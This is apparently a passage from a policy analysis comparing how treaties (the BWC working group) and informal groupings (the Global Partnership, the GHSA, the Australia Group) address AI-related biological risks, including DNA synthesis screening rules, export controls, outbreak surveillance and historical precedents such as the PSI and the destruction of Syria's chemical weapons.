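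The American policy replaces the 2024 framework that APP3 had encouraged suppliers worldwide to follow. President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace that framework, and the new policy came out 15 months after his deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. In the meantime, suppliers didn't know which rules would replace the framework.

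The new policy is stricter and requires anyone with federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in a laboratory) from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

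Under the 2024 framework, DNA suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance, but NIST will now test both suppliers and screening software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

The policy still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, so suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work also depends on available money, and a later president could change the policy. NTI wants Congress to close the gap by combining bipartisan House and Senate bills. The U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the commerce secretary to issue binding rules.

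California's law covers private customers too. Suppliers and equipment makers must follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly confirm that they do, or pay up to $5,000 per day of violation, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The law would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. But the White House replaced the framework about five weeks after the law passed, so a company selling to federally funded laboratories in California may have to show that it meets both the old standard and the new one. The open letter had advised states to build on existing federal guidelines, as California did.

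One of the letter's signatories argues for a single national standard in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, saying that different state rules would be hard to administer and that any standard needs audits and penalties.

In Europe, the Biotech Act would require companies to screen for high-risk products and report suspicious activity, and would cover benchtop machines. The reasoning, published by the Council of the European Union, is that differing or absent national rules raise companies' costs, create unfair competition and weaken prevention. Ministers had agreed their position on a companion directive by the summer, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*. In November the European Parliament voted to loosen rules on releasing genetically modified microbes, one of the directive's subjects, and the campaign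 group Save Our Seeds complained about the vote in *GM microbes* (2026). Neither the ministers' agreement nor the Parliament's vote requires suppliers to screen orders.

Britain surveyed how many suppliers and users follow its guidance and will decide over the next year whether to make it law. It has discussed screening with the EU. Hopkins also describes an initiative in New Zealand.

Hopkins argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies may adopt it to keep access to American customers. That should work for large exporters. A supplier that sells only in its own country would have no such incentive, and offering free software won't persuade one that doesn't want to check its customers.

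### The Australia Group's control lists

The Australia Group coordinates export controls. Its 42 participating countries and the EU change their common control lists by consensus, so any participant can block an addition. Each government then decides for itself whether to license an export.

For example, a company in Germany that wants to sell a large fermenter abroad may need a licence. German officials consider who the buyer is and what the machine could be used for. The Australia Group has no inspectors and can't overrule Germany, but participants exchange information about suspicious buyers and tell each other when they refuse a sale. This makes it harder for a refused buyer to try another member country.

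The lists also influence countries outside the group. In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) describes them as de facto international standards, though he notes renewed criticism of the group. In 2025, Albania and Montenegro formally adopted the group's rules without joining it, which no country had done since Kazakhstan in 2015. India is a member, but China and Russia are not.

The lists already cover software made for certain DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. This category is tied to particular machines, and most AI design tools fall outside it.

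Members have discussed AI more broadly but have not announced a control on it. At their June 2026 meeting in Paris, they "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the Australia Group (2026). They also updated their lists and discussed how to control technology that travels electronically, such as files and technical advice. Britain has given the group papers on AI risks and on disease surveillance, and plans to support further controls on toxins, equipment and technologies.

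A broad control on AI models would be hard to write because developers change models every few months, and the same model can design a vaccine or a toxin. Officials can describe a fermenter more easily, by its capacity. The group's controls also exempt software that is already in the public domain, which protects ordinary science but leaves most free design tools uncontrolled.

Britain also reports that it proposed and set up a G7 working group on biological weapons, which will consider advances in technology. The government hasn't explained how the group will work with the Global Partnership or whether it will deal with AI companies.

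### Detecting an outbreak

Detection is the last checkpoint, and it works the same way whether or not an attacker used AI. The GHSA and the Global Partnership both support disease surveillance, but neither can make a government look for a pathogen or report one.

Britain is trying metagenomic sequencing, the method SecureBio uses on wastewater, to diagnose patients with severe respiratory illness. Its network has 18 hospital sites. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. In a separate national programme, analysts received about 900 samples between October 2025 and March 2026 and found suspected pathogens in more than 90% of them.

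These are good results for ordinary infections, but they don't show how quickly doctors would recognise an engineered one. Britain's wastewater system tests for only 12 chosen pathogens across its 31 sites, so it would probably miss a new one. Countries with fewer laboratories will take longer to build such systems, though donors have begun to supply sequencing equipment in places such as Rabat.

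### What happens when anyone can download the model?

Open-weight models and free design tools show the limits of these arrangements. If a company outside the institutes' network planned to release a powerful general-purpose model for anyone to download, AISI could offer to test it first, but the company could refuse. If AISI tested the model after its release and found a serious danger, it could warn other governments and the company could improve its next model, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

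A company's own commitments are most useful before it releases a model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and strengthen safeguards later. It gives up most of that control when it publishes the model's weights, so it needs to be much surer about the risk beforehand. No informal grouping sets a common test that every developer must pass before publishing weights.

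The gap is wider for design tools. If a university team in a country outside the Australia Group publishes one, probably no institute has tested it, and the team may have no company policy or funder's condition to follow. Few such tools have any safeguards. The Global Partnership could pay for safety testing or help small teams assess their tools, but it would need the teams' consent.

Synthesis screening can still help in both cases. A supplier can check whether an order is dangerous without knowing which model produced the sequence or where the model's developer lives. But the screening software must recognise designs that differ from known pathogens, and NTI wants Congress to have NIST test it against AI-designed sequences. Better screening at a DNA company may therefore be the most useful response to an open model, even if neither the model's developer nor the developer's government belongs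 to any of these groupings.

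## Do informal groupings act faster than the treaties?

The Global Partnership and the GHSA's working group on biosecurity have agreed texts that deal with AI, while the BWC's parties have spent four years on a report they still haven't adopted. But neither has publicly named a new project that resulted from its text, so their lead so far is in agreeing texts.

### The case for small groups

The argument that informal groupings are faster rests on three premises: groups with fewer members agree sooner, agreements that parliaments don't have to ratify take effect sooner, and measures that take effect sooner lower the risk because people have less time to misuse a new technology before someone acts. All three have to hold, since a group could agree quickly on an ineffective measure.

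The best-known defence of small groups is Naím's 2009 magazine essay *Minilateralism*. (*New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the word "minilateralism" to the political economist Miles Kahler in 1992.) Naím argued that governments should stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite the smallest number that could have the largest effect on a problem, which he called the "magic number". For climate change he put it at about 20, because the 20 biggest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. Other countries could join later if they accepted the rules.

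Naím's test depends on which countries take part as much as on how many. His group for nuclear proliferation had 21 countries, including every state with nuclear weapons. By that test, the Global Partnership is the wrong group to deal with AI models, because China isn't a member. It is better suited to funding laboratories, since several of the largest donors belong to it.

*Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) lists several reasons why governments choose informal bodies, including speed, flexibility, control over information and the wish to protect sovereignty. An earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011), adds ambiguity and weaker enforcement. A government may therefore pick an informal grouping because it wants to act quickly, or because it wants to be seen to act without being held to commitments, and outsiders may be unable to tell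 which for years.

Informal bodies have multiplied while new treaties have become rarer. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count more than 140 informal organisations, up from 27 in 1990, while formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. Governments deposited about 35 multilateral treaties with the UN in each decade from 1950 to 2000 but only 20 in the next, according to E-International Relations, a website for scholars. The growth of informal bodies is weak evidence that they work, and Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, warns that many may be poorly matched to the problems they face.

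Other critics worry about legitimacy. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), an early reply to Naím, criticizes the debate for almost ignoring law and norms. RIFS (2026), a research institute in Potsdam, makes a more practical point about climate clubs, which G7 countries tend to dominate. If such a club's definition of "clean steel" became the world standard, producers in poorer countries could lose business under a rule they had no part in writing. A G7 standard for testing biological design tools could cause resentment in India or Nigeria for the same reason. If those governments then refused to use the standard, the club would lose much of the time it had saved by drafting it without them.

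### A toy model of agreement

Simple arithmetic shows why a group's size seems to matter so much. If a proposal needs every member's consent, and each government independently accepts it with a probability of 0.98, the chance that all n members accept is 0.98ⁿ.

| Group | Members | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 | 87% |
| Global Partnership | 31 | 53% |
| BWC, in round numbers | 190 | 2% |

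For 190 governments to have an even chance of agreeing, each one would have to be 99.6% likely to accept.

The model is misleading, though, because governments don't decide independently. EU countries often take a joint position, for example. If the 190 governments behaved like 20 blocs, the chance of agreement would be 67% rather than 2%.

In Geneva, the same governments also raise the same objections to one draft after another. The model instead treats each draft as independent, so a chair who kept trying would have an even chance of success after about 32 drafts. CBW Events names only two delegations, Iran and Russia, as having raised objections in the working group's recent sessions, fewer than the four or so the model would predict. Excluding those two would probably help more than excluding 150 others.

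The UN Security Council has only 15 members but often can't act, because any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The Global Partnership has twice as many members but reaches agreement far more easily, mainly because most of them are allies. Russia was a founder, and the other members would find it much harder to agree on anything today if it still took part.

How quickly governments agree also depends on what a proposal asks of them. A government that would never accept inspectors in its laboratories may still sign a statement that AI brings benefits and risks. Diplomats can nearly always make agreement more likely by weakening the text, so a quick agreement may only mean that nobody had to give anything up.

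The model's biggest flaw is that it doesn't apply to most of what the Partnership does, because a project needs only one willing donor and a willing host. If each member has a 10% chance of wanting to fund a given project, the chance that at least one of 31 members will is 1 − 0.9³¹, or 96%. With only seven members it would be 52%. A larger group therefore starts projects faster, even though it is slower to make decisions that need everyone's agreement.

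### Four years in the BWC Working Group

BWC parties set up their working group in December 2022, after failing for 21 years to agree on any serious way to strengthen the treaty. They gave it seven topics, including verification, assistance and new science, and 60 working days over four years. They encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025.

| Date | What had happened |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | A review conference sets up the group |
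| December 2024 | The chair circulates a draft decision on two new bodies, and Russia blocks the plan to adopt it at a special conference |
| July 2025 | The chair circulates the first "rolling text" on the wider topics |
| December 2025 | The group misses its target date with about half of its draft report agreed |
| February 2026 | Agreed text rises from about 60% to 75% |
| August 2026 | Agreed text reaches 93.5% |
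| 7–11 December 2026 | The last scheduled session |

The December 2025 figures come from CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and the February figures come from CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). All three percentages for 2026 include text that delegates had accepted only in informal talks.

A report that is 93.5% agreed may still be a long way from adoption. Delegates accept each paragraph provisionally, and no government is committed to any of it unless they adopt the whole report. They have also left the hardest subjects until last, including whether the new bodies must work by consensus, how much the yearly meeting of parties may decide, and how far exporting countries may restrict sales of biological equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes export restrictions as deeply contested.

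Informal agreement did not always last. On the first day of the August session, some delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in private consultations. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious". The pace improved the next day.

The United States was an obstacle too, along with Iran and Russia. In February it was the only country that wanted to remove every reference to fair representation of regions and of women among the treaty's scientific advisers. In August it objected to letting bodies that aren't BWC parties, such as the EU, pay into the proposed assistance fund. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute without EU money. The United States could take similar positions in the Partnership.

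Slow talks also lose expertise, because foreign ministries rotate their staff. Before 2022, several organisations had taught diplomats in Geneva how governments get useful advice from scientists, but by February 2026 only a handful of those diplomats were still in the talks. The EU now pays for a series of "Science for Diplomats" events, according to the Council of the European Union, partly to rebuild that understanding. Small delegations also had trouble in August, when the chair split the talks into parallel groups to save time and countries with one diplomat present couldn't follow them all.

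If the group adopts its report in December, the parties still have to act on it at a review conference in 2027. Meyer wants them to be able to put some decisions into practice there, because the following conference isn't due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, fears that the whole process "risks imploding" if the group fails. A few delegates have begun to talk quietly about moving the work to a different forum. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

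Ratification has played no part in this delay. A review conference can create advisory bodies, a fund and staff posts without sending anything to parliaments. The second premise may be true in general, but the BWC's slowness since 2022 has much more to do with the consensus rule.

### How the treaty would get scientific advice

The working group's proposal most relevant to AI is a standing mechanism for scientific advice. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that the 2022 conference decided in principle to develop one, along with a mechanism for assistance. At present, parties briefly review new science in a formal setting every five years.

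The mechanism would have two main layers. A Review Group, open to experts from every party, would choose topics within broad themes and report to governments every year. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would do much of the detailed work, and the parties would pay for its members' participation from their compulsory dues. The experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of the governments that nominated them. The mechanism could also form temporary working groups for urgent or specialised subjects.

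Suppose a university releases a free design tool in March that makes altering a toxin much easier. The mechanism's chair might propose a temporary group to study it. Under one option, the chair would write to all the parties, and the group would go ahead unless one objected. It could meet after 60 days' notice, or sooner if its members agreed, and governments could have some advice by the autumn. Under a stricter option that some delegations prefer, only a review conference could create such a group. If the last conference had just ended, governments would wait almost five years.

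Delegates had not settled that choice by the end of the February session. They also disagreed about how much the experts' reports should depend on consensus. A report that sets out both sides of a scientific dispute would be more useful than one that omits the dispute, and several of the delegations that want consensus say they could accept such a report. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, held discussions on the design during the August session (UNIDIR, 2026).

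The Global Partnership offers a fairly direct comparison, because its pilot programme also includes a search for worrying technologies. The search began about 14 months after Canada put technology on the Partnership's agenda, while the BWC mechanism still doesn't exist after 48 months. The informal grouping has been faster on this task. But the treaty's experts would have a dependable budget and could include Chinese and Russian scientists. The pilot is due to end in 2027, and neither country is in the Partnership.

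### The American plan to verify the BWC with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the United States had rejected a verification protocol in 2001 and had shown little enthusiasm for the idea since. Even Russia called it "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

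The plan had very little in it. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a detailed account on the biological and chemical weapons blog The Trench, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The White House and the State Department published no paper explaining the plan. At a UN committee that autumn, SIPRI reports, American diplomats invited other countries to join the initiative, but they submitted no working paper to the BWC talks in December.

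They did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI might help the treaty by helping governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and improve synthesis screening. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and didn't connect it with AI. Speakers avoided a question about how anyone would know that an AI system was fit for the job.

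Verifying compliance with AI is hard because a scan of publications and purchases can't prove what a laboratory's owners intend, and neither can a count of their equipment. A government accused on the basis of an American AI system's findings would also want to know what data the system used and who had trained it. Fluegel found that BWC experts were enthusiastic about AI as an aid to verification, but none thought it could fill the gap alone. He suggested that the parties treat the speech as a political opening and ask for something more modest, such as American AI tools to help poorer countries write their reports.

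When the working group met in August 2026, eleven months after the speech, the only paper before it at the opening was from Iran. By then the American delegation was questioning whether verification measures should be legally binding.

The episode doesn't fit the first premise well. A single government doesn't need anyone else's consent, so under the toy model it should act fastest. This one did announce its plan overnight, but it then produced no design, and that work is necessary even when nobody else has to agree. The new American policy on screening DNA orders was slow for similar reasons. It took effect 18 months after Trump ordered it, although no foreign government had a say.

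### Months from proposal to result

The table compares the treaty talks with the AI work of the Global Partnership and APP3, the GHSA's biosecurity working group. Where nothing has happened yet, the months run from the starting point to early December 2026.

| Step | BWC Working Group | Global Partnership | APP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | December 2022, mandate | February 2025, Canada's speech in Ottawa | 2023, yearly plan |
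| Text that the group has agreed | None after 48 months | Within 11 months | Within 18 months |
| Practical work | None | After about 14 months, a pilot | None on record |
| Money for a named new project | None | None on record after almost 22 months | None on record |
| Measured result | None | None | None |

The informal groupings are well ahead in agreeing texts, but their texts were easier to write. The Partnership's strategy lets each member decide how much to do, and APP3's statement imposes no obligations. The BWC group is trying to create permanent bodies, decide who pays for them and reopen the debate about verification that collapsed in 2001. If the Partnership's members had tried to agree on compulsory contributions to a common fund for AI safety, they might well still be negotiating.

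There is no measurable difference yet between the Partnership and the BWC in money or results. The Partnership may soon lead, because any member can fund a project as soon as a good one emerges from the pilot. The BWC's parties will need until at least the 2027 review conference to act.

AI companies work to a much shorter timetable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, or roughly one leading model every three months. At that rate, a single company would release three or four models while the Partnership wrote its strategy, six during its 18-month pilot, and 16 during the working group's four years. Not every release makes biological misuse easier, but neither treaty members nor an informal group of foreign ministries can assess each model and respond before the next one arrives, so both have to choose measures that will still be useful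 several models later.

### Two quick starts from the nuclear field

The Proliferation Security Initiative is probably the strongest precedent for speed, and Vabulas and Snidal (2020) use it as a leading example of an informal organisation. It grew out of an incident in December 2002, when Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen and the United States had to let it go because nobody had legal grounds to keep the cargo. President George W. Bush proposed the initiative on 31 May 2003. Eleven governments had agreed by 4 September on principles for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials.

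That October, German and Italian authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges. American officials presented this as the initiative's first great success, though one former official later said the operation was separate from it. More than 100 governments have since endorsed the principles, much as Naím would have hoped, but China and India have not.

The participants could start within months because they already had navies, customs officers and laws that let them search ships in their own ports. The principles gave them no new legal powers, so the United States later negotiated binding agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many shipowners register their vessels, to make it easier to board ships on the high seas. Governments that want to limit the biological risks of AI have fewer means already in place, since private companies own the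 leading models and few countries have a law that lets officials stop a release.

The Nuclear Security Summits took a little longer to begin and produced firmer results. In April 2009, President Barack Obama proposed a summit, and leaders from 47 countries met in Washington a year later. Each was encouraged to bring a specific promise. Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, by the next summit in 2012. The last of it left the country in March 2012, 23 months after the promise.

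Countries acted quickly largely because the next meeting had a fixed date and no president wanted to arrive with nothing to report. Smaller groups of countries also made joint pledges that the others were free to ignore, so nobody could hold them up. The Partnership's officials meet twice a year, but without the same pressure, because a missed deadline for a biosecurity project doesn't embarrass a head of government.

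The nuclear security summits ended in 2016, Obama's last full year in office, and Russia did not attend the final one. The leaders gave action plans to five existing bodies, including the Global Partnership. The uranium removed from Ukraine was not returned, but countries that had promised to keep improving their guards and inspections no longer had to answer to other leaders for their progress.

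The summits also helped a treaty amendment take effect. In 2005 governments had agreed to strengthen the main convention on protecting nuclear material, but the change needed ratification by two thirds of the parties. The leaders kept pressing each other to ratify it, and it entered into force in May 2016, almost 11 years after its adoption. This is good evidence for the second premise, because it shows that ratification can take a decade. WHO's Pandemic Agreement has also been slow. Governments adopted it in May 2025 but are still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines that come from them, and they now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

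### When a treaty body moved in days

Treaty bodies can also be quick. On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. On 14 September American and Russian negotiators agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The executive council of the OPCW, the body that runs the treaty, approved a destruction schedule on 27 September, 13 days after the deal. The UN Security Council endorsed it the same night. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, and by the end of the month Syria had destroyed the essential equipment at its declared production sites. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. No informal grouping described so far has produced a physical result of that size within nine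 months of a proposal.

Several things made this possible. The OPCW already had trained inspectors and a budget. Its 41-member council can decide by a two-thirds majority, so a single objector couldn't have stopped the operation, though all the members agreed. The treaty operation also relied on a bargain between Washington and Moscow, which had settled the main terms beforehand under the threat of air strikes, and on governments that voluntarily provided ships, money and destruction plants, much as donors do in the Partnership.

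It was also incomplete. Syria had not declared everything, and its air force used sarin again in April 2017.

The same treaty's rules also changed quickly in a less dramatic case. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, several governments proposed adding the Novichok family of nerve agents to the treaty's control lists. The parties agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. No parliament had to ratify it, because the convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes. The BWC has no such lists, inspectors or council, so its slowness is weak evidence about treaties in general.

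Syria also suggests that the smallest useful group may have two members. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, urged the American and Chinese presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons. Their countries are home to most of the companies that matter, so the pair comes close to Naím's magic number. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is far more sceptical and regards calls for an international agreement on the subject as "disconnected from reality". In 2013 Washington and Moscow could name the stockpile they wanted to remove and inspectors could weigh it, but inspectors would have nothing comparable to weigh under an agreement on AI models.

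### Does acting sooner lower the risk?

Speed helps only if somebody behaves differently as a result. APP3's 2024 statement needed no ratification, so suppliers could act on it the day it appeared. But the American screening policy it encouraged them to follow lost its political backing about seven months later. A slower group might have backed a more durable policy, or might have issued no statement at all.

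How much speed matters also depends on the measure. A warning about a dangerous open-weight model is far more useful before the company releases the model than a week afterwards. A six-month delay matters less for securing a pathogen store or training an epidemiologist, because these help against both natural outbreaks and attacks, whichever model an attacker has used. The Partnership's members act fastest on this second kind of work because they already have partners, contracts and budgets for it. Canada, for example, put its extra spending during COVID-19 through its existing biological programme. The members don't yet have partners, contracts or budgets for work on AI models.

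As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a club can agree within a year on a measure that cuts a certain risk by 10%, while a treaty body needs four years to agree on one that cuts it by 30% because it also covers countries outside the club. Over ten years, the club's measure is in force for nine years and removes the equivalent of 0.9 years of risk, while the treaty's is in force for six and removes 1.8. The treaty therefore removes twice as much risk if the parties are certain to agree, but on average no more than the club if the chance of agreement is even.

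The result changes if most of the harm would happen in the first four years, before many defences are ready. The treaty's measure would then arrive too late to prevent that harm, and even a weak measure from the club would be worth having. Someone who thinks AI will make biological attacks much easier by 2030 therefore has more reason to care about speed than someone who expects the risk to build up slowly over decades.
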